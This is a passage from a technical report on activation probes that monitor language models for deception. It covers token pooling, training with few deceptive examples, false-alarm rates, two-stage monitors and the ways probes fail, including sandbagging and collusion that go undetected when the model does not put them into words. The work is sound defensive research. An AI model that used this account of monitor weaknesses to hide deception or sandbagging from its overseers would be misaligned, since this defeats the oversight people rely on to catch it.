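| Covariance probe | Six layers and many tokens jointly | 0.98 | 5.5 million |
| Small transformer | Six layers and many tokens jointly | 0.98 | 8.1 million |

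The first two probes read the same numbers, so the rise from 0.89 to 0.94 comes from the nonlinear score. The further rise to 0.98 could come from the extra tokens, from weighing the layers together, or from the design of the probe. If the scores follow bell curves, the full improvement raises d′ from about 1.7 to 2.9.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) tested a combination that needs less compute, logistic probes from five neighbouring layers. On new kinds of collusion, the combination reached AUROCs of 0.72, 0.87 and 0.78 in the three larger models, while small neural networks that each read one of the layers averaged 0.56, 0.77 and 0.68. In the smallest model, an attention-based probe did slightly better than the five-layer combination. These comparisons change both the type of probe and the number of layers, so they don't isolate the effect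 of either.

### How averaging over tokens dilutes a signal

Pooling reduces a response's many token scores to one. With a linear probe, averaging the activations and then scoring the average gives the same result as scoring every token and averaging the scores.

Suppose deception raises the score by 4 on five tokens of a 500-token response, and every token has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over all 500 tokens shrinks the signal by a factor of 100, from 4 to 0.04, but shrinks the noise only by a factor of about 22 (√500), from 1 to 0.045. The averaged score therefore has a d′ of 0.89, although each of the five tokens has a d′ of 4. Someone who knew which five tokens to average would get a d′ of 8.9.

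If the signal is on k of T tokens, averaging over all T keeps a fraction k/T of the best possible d′². The same rule applies to reading a random fraction of equally noisy coordinates, but here the monitor reads every token and loses signal by averaging.

Real tokens from one response share a topic and a style, so their noise isn't independent. If the noise of any two tokens had a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the average would be 0.32 instead of 0.045, and d′ would fall to 0.13. A longer response would not help, because averaging doesn't remove noise that all tokens share.

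*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that averaging over tokens dilutes the signal in real activations. It uses pairs of texts that contain the same claim and differ only in the last token. The earlier activations are identical, so the difference between the two texts' averages is the difference at the last token divided by the number of tokens. In 5,030 pairs, the measured difference shrank by a factor almost exactly equal to the number of tokens.

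### Why the maximum causes more false alarms

Scoring a response by its highest token score avoids dilution, but any token in an honest response can then trigger a false alarm. If each honest token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a 500-token response has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance rises to 39% for 5,000 tokens and over 99% for 50,000. Correlated scores would make these figures lower, but longer responses would still produce more false alarms.

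To keep the FPR at 1% for 500 tokens, the threshold on the highest score must be 4.1 standard deviations above the honest mean, compared with 2.3 for a single token. Whether using the highest score is worthwhile depends on how the signal is spread across tokens. The table compares the earlier case with one in which deception raises the score by only 0.2, but on every token. It assumes independent noise. For the earlier case, it also assumes that the five tokens are in the same block of ten and don't include the last token of the response. All of the figures are inferences.

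| Score used | Caught at 1% FPR: strong signal on 5 tokens | Caught at 1% FPR: weak signal on all 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 8% | 98% |
| Highest single token | 95% | 2% |
| Highest average among 50 blocks of ten | over 99% | 9% |
| Last token | 1% | 2% |

The example understates how useful the last token can be, because a language model can carry information forward from earlier tokens. How much reaches the last token depends on the task. *Pool Me Wisely* (2025) found that in Qwen2.5-14B, the last token gave 91% accuracy at predicting the next token, while averaging across tokens gave 54%. For sorting banking questions by topic, the last token gave 34% and averaging gave 85%.

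Experiments on probes also disagree about the best method. When McKenzie and colleagues used probes to detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, plain and weighted averages did best, and the last token consistently did poorly. They suggest that judging the stakes often depends on every token. The maximum nearly matched the averages on one medical dataset, perhaps because a few specific words revealed the stakes. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for detecting environmental content in company reports, while the maximum worked best for social and governance content.

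Changing the pooling method after training can also reduce performance. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions at the last token, then applied them to every token and kept the highest score. This was worse than reading only the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC. The directions were not fitted to the other tokens, so the result doesn't show that a probe trained with max pooling would fail.

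### Long texts and learned pooling

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. It computes two weighted sums of each token's activation, one to set the token's weight and one to score it. It takes the exponentials of the first sums and scales them to add up to one, then uses the results as weights to average the scores.

Giving revealing tokens more weight reduces dilution but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the probe gives each of five revealing tokens 400 times the weight of an ordinary one. In a 500-token response, the five get 80% of the total weight. In a text of 900,000 tokens, they get 0.2%, because the small weights of all the other tokens add up.

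Kramár and colleagues ran into this problem on Gemini. They hid short cyberattack requests among code from large repositories and compared them with harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They trained every probe except the one in the last row on short prompts only, and set all the thresholds on short prompts.

| Pooling method | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
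|---|---|---|
| Average of linear scores | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest running average of linear scores | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Sum of 20 separate maxima | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest attention-weighted average in a 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

On short attacks, the first three methods performed similarly, missing between 10% and 14%. The choice of pooling method made little difference except on long text. Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe but cost 22 times as much, because the saved activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory. The window method performed nearly as well without the added cost.

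Cunningham and colleagues also smooth their scores over 16 tokens during training so that one spurious token can't trigger an alarm. Once the monitor is in use, they switch to a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

They made a second change because their labels apply to whole exchanges. Two exchanges can share a harmless beginning even if only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared beginning toward 50%, since it appears once under each label. They instead gave most of the training weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so a low score on the harmless beginning is barely penalized. Both changes lowered the success rate of attacks, and combining them worked best. Deception labels have the same problem, since a response labelled as deceptive may contain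 only one false sentence.

Asking the model a follow-up question can bring the information to a known position, so the monitor doesn't have to search for the revealing tokens. This takes a little extra computation, and the wording can matter. In the smallest model that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested, changing the question shifted a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33, but in models of the same family with 9 billion parameters or more, it shifted by at most 0.06. On another set of long agent tasks, they had to ask specifically about a hidden side task to avoid too many false alarms.

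### More width, more layers or more tokens

These studies don't vary width, layers and tokens separately on the same deception data. Natarajan and colleagues came closest by comparing 2,000 probes. The training instructions affected performance far more than the layer did, and the choice of tokens affected it least. Token choice explained 0.6% of the variation in performance on Gemma-2-9B and 0.3% on Llama-3.3-70B, where the layer explained 5.8%.

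Layers and token positions may still matter. On Gemma, the researchers compared only layers 20, 25 and 31, and they averaged over different sets of tokens, such as the first five or all but the last five. They didn't test taking the maximum across tokens or learning a weight for each. Combining results from several datasets can also hide a layer's effect if that layer helps on one dataset and hurts on another, as happened in Mistral.

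For a 500-token answer from Llama-3.3-70B, a monitor that reads every layer at one token reads 655,360 activation values, while one that reads a single layer at every token reads 4.1 million.

A monitor can cover many layers and tokens without keeping the full width of each activation. The covariance probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on Kimi K3 starts with 43,008 numbers per token, from six layers of width 7,168. It rescales each layer, then reduces the numbers to 128 learned weighted sums. The probe averages half of these sums over the tokens and measures how the other half vary together from token to token. Storing only the 128 sums would take 1/336 of the space and still let the probe compute the same score, so its AUROC would remain 0.98. A 500-token response would require 64,000 numbers, less than a tenth of the number needed to store every layer of Llama-3.3-70B at a single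 token.

But the probe learned those sums from about 153,000 labelled transcripts, and its performance was still improving as the researchers added more. The archive would also keep only what helped detect the falsehoods in that training set. Builders who want to search it later for another kind of deception would need to add random projections from each layer and token they want to cover.

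## Training and setting thresholds when deception is rare

Few monitor builders will have as many labelled examples of deception as Hollinsworth and colleagues did. If a model has shown some kind of deception only five times, builders will have just those five examples, along with as many honest ones as they can store. Five examples may be too few to locate the signal, even if it is strong in what the monitor reads.

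### How separation depends on the number of examples

With few examples, builders can use the difference between the average deceptive and average honest activations as the probe's weights. Suppose the background has a standard deviation of 1 in each of d directions, and deception adds a fixed shift Δ of length a. (After whitening, a is the d′ of the best possible linear probe.) The builders have n deceptive examples and enough honest ones to know the honest average exactly. Let that average be zero.

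The average of the n deceptive activations is then Δ + e, where e is the background noise that survives the averaging. This noise has a variance of 1/n in each direction, so its squared length over all d directions is about d/n. The probe's weights are w = Δ + e, and its separation follows in three steps:

- Honest responses score zero on average, and new deceptive ones score w·Δ = a² + e·Δ. Because e points in a random direction, e·Δ is small, so the means lie about a² apart.
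- The standard deviation of the score within each group is the length of w, which is √(a² + d/n).
- Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives d′ = a² / √(a² + d/n), or

d′ = a / √(1 + d/(n·a²))

Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, prove a version of this for two groups of comparable size. The case where the number of honest examples grows without limit is inferred from their result, as are the calculations below.

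For a shift of 10 in 4,096 dimensions, five examples leave noise with a squared length of 4,096/5, or 819, compared with 100 for the shift. The probe's d′ is therefore 100/√(100 + 819), or 3.3. With forty examples, the noise's squared length falls to 102 and d′ rises to 7.0.

| Deceptive examples (n) | d′ when a = 10 | d′ when a = 5 | d′ when a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
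| 40 | 7.0 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 200 | 9.1 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.8 | 4.6 | 2.5 |

A probe reaches 71% of its best possible d′ when n equals d/a², which is 41 examples for a shift of 10 and 455 for a shift of 3. A weaker signal therefore has a lower best possible d′ and needs more examples to get near it.

The probe scores its own training examples much higher than new ones. In the case with five examples, the training examples average 919 because the probe's weights contain the noise in those examples, while new deceptive responses average only 100, with a standard deviation of 30. If the builders set the threshold halfway between the two training averages, at 460, the monitor would miss practically every new case. If they instead set it at the score that only 1% of fresh honest responses exceed, about 71, the same probe would catch 83% of new deceptive responses.

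### Reading fewer numbers

One might hope that a random projection would help, since a probe with fewer inputs has fewer weights to learn. It does cut the noise in the weights, from d/n to M/n. But it also cuts the squared length of the shift, from a² to a²·M/d. The ratio of the two is still d/(n·a²), so

d′ (M readings) ≈ √(M/d) · a / √(1 + d/(n·a²))

Random projections save storage but don't reduce the number of labeled examples needed. With 410 random readings, the probe trained on five examples drops from 3.3 to 1.0, and the builders still need 41 examples to reach 71% of the new, lower ceiling.

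A probe that reads only well-chosen directions needs fewer labeled examples. Suppose fifteen directions contain half of the shift's squared length, or 50 of the original 100. With five examples, the noise in the fifteen weights has a squared length of 15/5, or 3. The separation is 50/√53, or 6.9, about twice what a full-width probe achieves with the same examples. But the separation can't exceed 7.1 however many examples are added, so the full-width probe does better beyond about 41 examples.

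The builders still have to find the fifteen directions. If these are single coordinates with equal shifts, the five examples can also be used to find them. Picking the fifteen coordinates with the largest average differences would typically get eleven or twelve right and three or four wrong, giving a d′ of about 5.6. If the signal is spread over thousands of coordinates, this selection fails, and the builders need another source of directions, such as the components that Yoo and Skapars had a language model choose.

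Fan and Fan simulated a similar problem with 4,500 features, about 90 of which differed between the groups, many only slightly. They trained on 30 examples per group. A classifier that used every feature got 25% of new cases wrong. Ranking the features by a t-test and keeping however many from the top worked best cut the error to 1.3%. Ranking them by their true differences, which nobody would know in practice, cut it to 0.2%. When they projected the data onto a single random direction, the error was 49.9%. Even a feature that carries some signal can make a classifier worse, because the noise in its estimated weight can outweigh the signal.

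Five examples can be enough for a monitor that reads the full activation space if the shift in activations is large enough. In *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) tested an image-recognition network on 1,000 kinds of object it had not seen in training. They averaged the network's activations for a few pictures of each kind, then assigned each new picture to whichever of two kinds had the nearer average. This method was right 98.6% of the time with five pictures of each kind and 92.0% with one.

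In the formula above, the number of examples needed depends on how a² compares with d, the total background variance. If the shift were as long as a typical background activation, a² would equal d and one example would be enough to reach 71% of the ceiling. A shift of 10 in 4,096 dimensions is only about a sixth that long, so success with pictures of animals is weak evidence about deception.

Sorscher and colleagues also calculated that if the classifier reads only M neurons, its signal-to-noise ratio falls by a factor of √(1 + D/M), where D is the participation ratio of the variation within one kind of object. In their network D was about 35, so reading 200 neurons lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by only 8%. If the variation filled all 4,096 dimensions equally, it would fall by a factor of 4.6, close to what the √(M/d) rule predicts.

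### Experiments with few labelled examples

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested probes in almost this situation in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, first presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025. They used probes to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, and to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on MASK, which pressures a model to give wrong answers to questions it can answer correctly. They trained each probe once with equal numbers of positive examples (spam or dishonest answers) and negative ones, and once with all the negative examples they had (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty).

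The table gives the average change from using all the negatives, for the five probes with the highest AUROC.

| Task | Positive examples | Change in AUROC | Change in share caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |

The sample-size formula predicts a gain of about this size. With only n honest examples, the honest average is as noisy as the deceptive one, so the noise in the weights doubles from d/n to 2d/n. For a shift of 10 and five examples of each kind, d′ would be 2.4 instead of 3.3, and the AUROC would be 0.955 instead of 0.990. With a hundred of each, both AUROCs would be above 0.999. Extra honest examples therefore help at most as much as doubling the number of deceptive ones, although in practice they also help the builders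 measure the background.

The extra negatives did not clearly help when Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email probes on text messages. With 1 to 10 positives, using all the negatives raised the AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% FPR by 3.1 percentage points. With 50 to 150 positives, both measures fell.

They also had GPT-4o-mini write more spam emails, based on the few real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way raised the AUROC by 0.026 and the share caught by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the real examples. Ten or twenty times as many synthetic examples made the average probe worse, probably because it learned the style of the generated text. Some of the generated emails were also very similar to one another. A model might produce even less varied examples of a kind of deception that people have seen only twice.

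In a third experiment, with Qwen3 models of different sizes, probes on larger models tended to need fewer positive examples to detect spam, though the trend had exceptions. This is encouraging for monitors of frontier models, but spam is an easy concept for a language model. The MASK test is closer to what a deception monitor must do, but it contains only one, known kind of dishonesty. The probes in both experiments also read only one layer per model.

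Builders can also strengthen the signal instead of collecting more examples. Tillman and Mossing (2025) did this with GPT-4o in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. They asked the model whether a passage contained, for example, violence, then trained a linear probe on the last token of the prompt. They compared this "prompted probing" with ordinary probes and with probes on SAE features, on tasks that included detecting harassment, violence and the model's own wrong answers to factual questions.

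Prompted probing generally needed the fewest examples, and its lead over an ordinary last-token probe was widest when examples were scarce. Given enough training data, all the probes could beat the model's own yes-or-no answer. Putting labelled examples into the prompt did not improve that answer and tended to make it worse on the harassment and violence tasks. As with the follow-up questions in deception probes, the prompt probably gathers the relevant information at one token, which increases a. Tillman and Mossing warn that adding a question, unlike using an ordinary probe, also reveals the monitoring to the model, which could prompt a deceptive model to hide.

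A third option is to train mostly on synthetic data and add a few real cases. McKenzie and colleagues used text written by GPT-4o to train probes to detect high-stakes conversations, then continued training on conversations from the setting where the probes would be used. As few as 32 of these, half of them high-stakes, improved the probes, and with more, the probes outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The synthetic data still helped when they had 256 real conversations.

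With thousands of training examples, the variety of scenarios seems to have a limited effect. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained 640 probes on one large Qwen model, keeping the number of examples fixed while drawing them from 1 to 28 families of scenarios. When the probes were tested on agents carrying out secret side tasks, using more families clearly raised the AUROC in only 16 of 108 comparisons.

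### How many false alarms a rare signal allows

Suppose a model writes a million responses and ten of them are deceptive. A monitor with a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% raises about 10,000 false alarms. Even if it catches all ten deceptive responses, only about one alarm in a thousand is correct. The FPR must be 1 in 100,000 to bring the false alarms down to about ten.

If honest and deceptive scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a threshold z standard deviations above the honest mean catches a share Φ(d′ − z) of deceptive cases, where d′ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 requires z = 4.26. Catching 95% of deceptive cases at that threshold requires d′ to exceed z by 1.64, so d′ must be about 5.9.

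| FPR | False alarms per million responses | Share of alarms that are correct | d′ needed to catch 95% | AUROC at that d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 4.0 | 0.998 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 4.7 | 0.9996 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9% | 5.4 | 0.99993 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 49% | 5.9 | 0.99999 |

According to the sample-size formula, a full-width probe needs about 22 deceptive examples to reach a d′ of 5.9 if the shift is 10, and about 3,700 if the shift is 6. If the shift is below 5.9, no number of examples is enough. The probe trained on five examples of the stronger signal has a d′ of 3.3 and an AUROC of 0.99, but it would catch only 17% of deceptive responses at this FPR.

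### Why a high AUROC does not settle the matter

The AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of deceptive cases caught against the FPR. FPRs below 1 in 100,000 cover a hundred-thousandth of the horizontal axis, so the share caught in that range can change the AUROC by at most 0.00001.

Monitors with the same AUROC can produce very different numbers of false alarms. In an invented example, two monitors both have an AUROC of exactly 0.99. The first scores 1% of honest responses (perhaps stories about con artists) above every deceptive one and the rest below, so it can't catch any deception without about 10,000 false alarms per million responses. The second scores 98% of deceptive responses above every honest one, and the scores of the other 2% are distributed like those of honest responses. It can catch that 98% with no false alarms.

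Real detectors show the same problem even when positives are much more common. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, but at a 1% FPR the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports on a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it would raise 12 false alarms for every correct one if 2% of agent runs were attacks. If 0.1% were attacks, only 0.4% of its alarms would be correct.

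The share of correct alarms also depends on the kind of honest cases. At 2% prevalence, 11.7% of the same detector's alarms were correct when all the honest cases were ordinary runs, but only 3.9% were correct when all of them were deliberately difficult.

Builders rarely know the prevalence of deception either. If it were one in a million instead of ten in a million, the share of correct alarms in the last row of the table would drop from 49% to 9% for the same monitor. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which is about defences against deepfake fraud, recommends reporting the share of correct alarms for a range of plausible prevalences. It also suggests running checks only at high-value decision points, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. Builders could similarly run a deception monitor mainly on an agent's final reports, if most of the deception occurs there.

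Choosing a threshold also requires judging how bad each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, with ten times as much weight on the FPR for ordinary traffic as on the share of attacks missed. If ten responses in a million were deceptive, one missed deception would count as much as 10,000 false alarms under the same weights. This might be reasonable if a computer checks the alarms, but probably not if each one blocks a user or takes an engineer an afternoon to investigate.

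### Checking a very low false positive rate

If a monitor raises no false alarms on N independent honest responses, its builders can say with 95% confidence that its true FPR is below about 3/N, a result known as the rule of three. It holds because a monitor with a true FPR of f has a (1 − f)^N chance of raising no false alarms on those responses, and this chance falls to 5% when f is about 3/N.

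Confirming an FPR below 1% this way takes 300 honest responses, and confirming an FPR below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000. The same bound holds if the builders set the threshold at the highest score among the 300,000, as long as they did not train the probe on those responses. The responses also have to resemble real traffic, and 300,000 variations on a few hundred prompts provide much weaker evidence than 300,000 separate conversations.

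A monitor whose true FPR is exactly 1 in 100,000 has a 95% chance of raising at least one false alarm and failing this test. To pass three times out of four, a monitor needs a true FPR of about 1 in a million. The builders could instead allow one or two false alarms and test more responses, about 474,000 if they allow one.

A few thousand test responses provide almost no information about the far tail of the score distribution, so fitting a bell curve to them can put the threshold in the wrong place. For a target FPR of 1 in 100,000, the fitted curve would put the threshold 4.26 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores actually followed a Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which looks much like a bell curve near the middle, the FPR at that threshold would be about 1 in 740. A million responses would then produce about 1,350 false alarms instead of ten.

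Unlabelled traffic is a convenient source of honest responses, and a few deceptive ones barely affect the honest average used in training. In this test, however, they can be miscounted as false alarms. If ten responses per million are deceptive, 300,000 responses contain about three, and a good monitor will flag them, so someone has to examine every alarm to decide whether it is false.

The builders also need deceptive examples that they haven't used in training, to measure what share of deception the monitor catches. If it catches all of ten such examples, the true share could still be as low as 74%. The builders need 59 examples without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 95% of deception. With the strong signal in the earlier example, 22 examples were enough to train a good enough probe, so testing that probe would take more than twice as many examples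 as training it. If ten responses per million are deceptive, the builders should expect to find 59 deceptive ones in about six million responses.

### Passing suspicious cases to a costlier check

A monitor can reach an FPR of 1 in 100,000 by following the probe with a second check. The probe can flag 1% of honest responses and pass everything it flags to a slower, more accurate reviewer, such as a person or a language model that reads the whole transcript. Of a million responses, about 10,000 reach the second stage. If that stage wrongly judges 0.1% of the honest ones deceptive, ten false alarms remain. If each stage catches 95% of the deceptive responses it receives, the two together catch 90%.

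The first stage then needs a d′ of only 4.0, so it can read less. With a shift of 10, equal background variance and the best weights, a probe on random projections needs about 1,430 readings to reach a d′ of 5.9, but only about 650 to reach 4.0. Testing also takes less compute, because all 300,000 honest responses still have to pass through the probe but only about 3,000 go on to the second stage. By the rule of three, 3,000 responses are just enough to confirm the second stage's FPR of 0.1%.

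That 0.1% must hold for the honest responses that the probe flags, which are likely to be harder than average to classify. The two stages therefore work best when they make different mistakes. If the second stage also wrongly flags half of the stories about con artists, and these stories make up half of what the probe flags, about 2,500 false alarms remain instead of ten.

Kramár and colleagues compared their chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they prompted to detect cyberattack requests, and found that each did better on a different kind of attack. The probe missed 2.4% of attacks disguised with known jailbreaks, and Flash missed 8.7%. On attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash 21%. They then combined the two by setting two thresholds, using the probe's verdict when its score was very low or very high and sending the rest to Flash.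 Sending about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower weighted error than either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide.

McKenzie and colleagues also combined probes with language models by sending the cases closest to the probe's median score to a language model. Even a language model that did worse than the probe improved the result. Choosing cases near the median makes sense in their test data, where half the conversations were high-stakes. When deception is rare, almost every case near the median is honest, so the language model should get the highest-scoring cases instead.

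Anthropic's monitor for weapons-related requests works this way. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the first stage can flag much more traffic than a single monitor could, because a flag sends the exchange to another check without showing the user a refusal. In an early version, the stages were separate language models, and the first cost about a third as much to run as the second. About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage, so the first accounted for 77% of the total cost. Replacing the first model with a linear probe and adding a probe to the second stage cut the system's running cost to about an eighth. Its flag rate of 0.05% is very low for a production monitor, but would still produce 500 alarms per million responses, or fifty for every deceptive response in the example.

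The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens to flagged responses. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) studies a lie detector that developers use during training to send suspicious responses to a more careful and more expensive labeller. In the standard version, a false alarm only wastes that labeller's time. In another version, every flagged response gets a negative reward, so false alarms penalise the model for telling the truth.

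A second stage can remove false alarms, but it can't catch deceptive responses that the probe scored too low to pass on. Checking a random sample as well would hardly help. If the sample had 10,000 responses, the same number the probe passes on, it would have only about a 10% chance of containing a deceptive one.

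## Errors that reading more activations does not remove

Reading more activations and training on more labelled examples each remove some of a probe's errors. Neither helps if an honest response looks deceptive in every coordinate. Reading more activations also doesn't correct a probe that has learned to recognise words in the prompt instead of deception, or one that was trained on wrong labels.

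### Noise along the signal's own direction

In the invented two-coordinate example, response length moves x₁ and x₂ together and deception moves them apart, so subtracting one from the other cancels the length effect. If deception instead raised both coordinates by 1.5, a deceptive response would look like a slightly longer honest one. The best d′ would be 0.294 for x₁ alone, 0.297 for both coordinates, and 0.300 for a thousand coordinates that behave the same way. Reading more coordinates averages out the noise that each has separately, but not the length effect they all share. That effect has a standard deviation of 5, so d′ cannot exceed 1.5/5, or 0.3.

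Neuroscientists call this kind of shared noise information-limiting correlations, or differential correlations. In *Information-limiting correlations*, Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2014) concluded that only these correlations set an upper limit on how much information a population of neurons can encode. They expected them to be very small and masked by correlations that don't set such a limit, which makes them hard to measure directly.

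The ceiling follows from how a linear probe works. Let Δ be the shift that deception causes, and suppose every response, honest or deceptive, also moves by a random multiple of Δ with variance ε. Scale the probe's weights so that a full shift of Δ raises the score by 1. The random multiple then adds a variance of ε to the score whatever the weights are, so d′ can't exceed 1/√ε. If each of the M readings would contribute the same amount c to d′² without this shared noise, the remaining noise adds a variance of 1/(cM). Therefore

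d′² = 1 / (1/(cM) + ε)

The next table uses invented numbers, with c set to 0.01. The random movement along Δ has a standard deviation of one third of the shift, so ε is 1/9 and the ceiling is 3.

| Readings (M) | d′ without the shared noise | d′ with it | Deceptive cases caught at 1% FPR, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 3.16 | 2.18 | 44% |
| 4,096 | 6.40 | 2.72 | 65% |
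| 8,192 | 9.05 | 2.85 | 70% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 3.00 | 75% |

At 100 readings the shared noise adds little error, so a small pilot study would not reveal it. At 4,096 readings it is the main source of error, and doubling the readings lets the monitor catch only another 5% of the deception.

In a brain, such noise can come from the input. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* explains that cortical neurons receive their input from a smaller population and inherit its noise along with its signal. The inherited noise looks exactly like the signal, so adding more cortical neurons can't average it away. Tatsukawa and Teramae derive the same result in a model where the stimulus itself is noisy. If the stimulus noise has variance σ₁², the information can't exceed 1/σ₁² however many neurons respond. (The information here is Fisher information, which for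 two similar stimuli is proportional to d′².)

### Do large recordings show a ceiling?

Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, looked for the ceiling on information in the visual cortex of mice. They recorded 273 to 386 neurons at a time while the mice watched stripes drift in one of eight directions, then measured how well a linear decoder could tell two directions apart. Each added neuron contributed less information than the one before. When they shuffled the trials separately for each neuron, which removes shared noise, the information grew linearly with the number of neurons.

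They also used a simple graphical test. Under the saturating formula, 1/information plotted against 1/(number of neurons) is a straight line, which meets the vertical axis above zero if information has a ceiling. The line met the axis above zero in every session. By extrapolating, they estimated that tens of thousands of neurons hold 95% of the information about direction, with 48,000 as a conservative figure. The mouse's primary visual cortex has between 283,000 and 655,500 neurons.

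Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026) disagree in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*. They analysed recordings of about 20,000 neurons in each of five mice and found that the largest noise components overlap with the signal, but not enough to cap the information. In one mouse, they estimate that information grows roughly as the square root of the number of neurons, so each doubling of the neurons would raise d′ by about 20%.

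They also warn that the saturating formula can fit a limited range of data very well even if there is no ceiling. Kafashan and colleagues had conceded that only recording every neuron could rule out further growth.

Discarding low-variance components can also make information appear to level off when it does not. This happened when Moosavi and colleagues applied an earlier study's dimension-reduction method to simulated neurons with unlimited information. In the recordings by Kafashan and colleagues, the components that held 90% of the noise variance held only 59% of the information. If a monitor's accuracy levels off after PCA, the cause may therefore be the information PCA discarded rather than a limit in the activations.

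### The counterpart in a language model

A model produces the same activations each time it processes the same text, so the noise that matters to a monitor is the variation between honest responses. By analogy with the neuroscience, this variation limits detection if the activations for honest responses vary along the same direction in which deception shifts them.

Suppose a probe's score reflects how strongly the model represents its own statement as false. An honest guess that the model half doubts would score between a confident truth and a lie. If doubt affects all the activation coordinates in the same proportions as lying does, reading more of them can't distinguish the guess from a lie.

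An honest story about a con artist could also raise the score, but it may be easier to classify correctly because the activation probably contains other features that mark it as fiction. A probe can use those features to subtract the fiction's effect on the score, as it subtracts x₂ from x₁ in the original example. The ceiling comes only from variation that leaves no other trace in the activations the monitor reads. Another layer or token may hold such a trace, so a ceiling at one layer may not apply to the whole model.

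### Probes that respond to the text

Most deception datasets contain evidence of the deception in the text, such as instructions to deceive in the system prompt or a plan to deceive in the model's written reasoning. A probe can score well by detecting this evidence, in which case a monitor that reads only the text could do as well.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) tested linear probes that detect sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. When the researchers filtered out the tokens that revealed the behaviour, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. Researchers routinely filter such tokens when they evaluate monitors that read a model's output.

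They also trained models to show the behaviour without ever putting it into words:

| Behaviour | AUROC with textual evidence | AUROC on models trained not to verbalise |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 |

If the scores are normally distributed, the d′ for sandbagging falls from about 1.7 to almost zero. Missing text may not explain the whole drop, because training a model to misbehave can also weaken detectors, as Cooney and colleagues found for lying. The filtering results are clearer evidence because they don't depend on retraining the model.

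Probes for other behaviours have the same weakness. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that probes for malicious intent fell from an AUROC of 1.0 to below 0.10 after highly predictive words were removed. An AUROC that low means that the activations still differed between the groups, but the probes' weights had the wrong sign. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* separated the purpose of a prompt from its format and found that probes for evaluation awareness responded overwhelmingly to the structured format typical of benchmarks.

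### What activations add to reading the text

*Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) proposes judging a probe by how much its output improves a monitor. The paper compares a black-box monitor, which has no access to the model's internals, with a white-box monitor that also receives the probe's output at each token. It describes the improvement from existing deception probes as weak but encouraging.

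Results were similar in a July 2026 lie-detection contest, where nineteen teams submitted detectors for models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. The research group EleutherAI built a black-box detector around a much smaller model, which answered each question itself and then judged whether the larger model's reply was deceptive. Its average AUROC was 0.926, which rose to 0.945 when internal signals were added. The team that overtook EleutherAI reached about 0.95 without internal signals and 0.97 with them.

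Activations may account for little of even this small gain. EleutherAI's main addition was to show the suspect model its own conversation, ask whether the reply was honest, and read the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". The detector used a linear probe only when a conversation involved tools and contained no claims that the judge could check. EleutherAI had found that every probe it tested did very well on some datasets and worse than chance on at least one other.

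The contest favoured black-box methods because many of the lies concerned general knowledge, which the judge could check from memory. EleutherAI doubts that a weak judge will do as well when a stronger model misreports new research or leaves something out of a long report. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues that black-box monitoring has structural limitations and that using internal representations is more promising. That may be true of deception that leaves no textual evidence, but the sandbagging result above suggests that linear probes can fail there too.

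### When the labels are wrong

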